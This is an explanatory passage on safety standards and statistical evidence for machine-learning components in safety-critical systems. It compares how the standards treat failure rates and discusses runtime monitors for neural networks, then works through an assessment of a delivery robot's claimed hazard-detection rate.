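IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets numerical targets, including one for the probability that a system fails when it has to act, which is close to a classifier's miss rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but states that very low failure rates are very difficult to demonstrate this way.

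Standards for autonomous and learned systems rely more on a reasoned argument. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that road vehicles cause even though nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a vision network may miss a pedestrian in glare while working as designed. Manufacturers have to look for such situations, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and choose tests that can show whether the vehicle stays within that limit.

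ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive the AI component's requirements from the whole vehicle's safety requirements, show that their data are suitable, and keep monitoring the component after release. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a complete safety case for an autonomous product. The manufacturer must also track measurements during use that would reveal a false assumption in the safety case. UL 4600 does not set a single failure rate that every product must meet.

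The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for the kind of bound described here. Its 2024 guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and give quantified bounds on how well the model will perform on new data.

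Under any of these documents, a bound on the miss rate can be useful evidence, but it isn't a complete safety argument. The manufacturer also has to justify the target, the backup and the conditions of use.

### The dispute over provable guarantees

Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot give learned components the provable guarantees that critical systems need. Methods for mathematically proving a network's properties work only on networks much smaller than those in common use, or on small changes to an image. Testing can find errors in larger networks but cannot show that none remain. They also consider an absolute guarantee impossible in practice, because nobody can specify everything that might happen in an open environment.

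Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a monitor that compares the network's internal activations with recorded examples. Engineers group similar examples into "good" boxes of correct decisions and "bad" boxes of errors. The monitor accepts a new decision if it falls into a good box and rejects it if it falls into a bad one. Engineers can then use statistics to bound the error within each box and the chance that the monitor wrongly judges whether a new input belongs to one of the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining these bounds for future work.

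The result would be a PAC bound, so it would need similar amounts of data. With 1,000 boxes, engineers would need almost 300,000 error-free examples to demonstrate an error rate below 1% in each box, even before correcting for the number of boxes. This approach could show where a network is unreliable, but it wouldn't make an error rate of 3 in 100 million easier to demonstrate.

The criticism of existing methods is too strong when applied to statistical guarantees. If a finished classifier catches all 299 hazards in an independent sample, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of hazards in the population they came from. The criticism is more convincing when applied to guarantees that allow no uncertainty, such as those from perception contracts, because real networks sometimes violate their contracts.

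Bensalem and colleagues relate the dispute to two views of safety. On the "binary" view, engineers find the exact boundary of what a system can do safely and keep the system inside it. Bensalem and colleagues favour the "probabilistic" view, on which the boundary is too blurred for this and engineers should estimate how likely each outcome is. In practice an assessor needs both approaches, because a probability means little until someone defines the conditions it applies to.

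### Checking one claim

Suppose a supplier advertises the delivery robot as "99% safe with 95% confidence", based on a test in which the classifier caught all 299 hazards. The table shows what an assessor might find in the supplier's file.

| Question | What the file shows | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| What is the 99% a percentage of? | Hazards, not deliveries or hours | At 36 hazards an hour, a 1% miss rate means a missed hazard about every 2.8 hours |
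| Which situations does the test cover? | 40 drives in two offices, all in daylight | Images from one drive are not independent. Counting one hazard per drive, the upper limit on the miss rate is 7.2%, not 1%, and it doesn't apply at night or in a hospital |
| Did the supplier use the test data for anything else? | It compared four networks on the same hazards and kept the best | After correcting for four attempts, the limit is 10.4% |
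| Which policy was driving? | A person with a joystick | The robot's own planner may choose different hazards, including ones that the classifier tends to miss |
| Does the backup work? | Braking tests on dry carpet only | The robot may not stop in time on a wet tiled floor, even if the classifier is right |
| How often does the robot refuse safe actions? | No figure | The robot may be too cautious to finish its deliveries |
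| What has changed since the test? | A new camera lens and a retrained network | The result applies to a product that the supplier no longer sells |

The supplier can claim, with 95% confidence, that an earlier version of its classifier missed at most 10.4% of the hazards that a human operator met in two offices in daylight. To make a claim about the current robot, it should freeze the whole system and test complete deliveries, using the robot's own planner and brakes, in buildings like the customer's. If 299 independent deliveries produced no failures, the supplier could claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such deliveries are safe. At five minutes per delivery, the test would take about 25 hours, and the claim would still allow one failure about every eight hours of driving.
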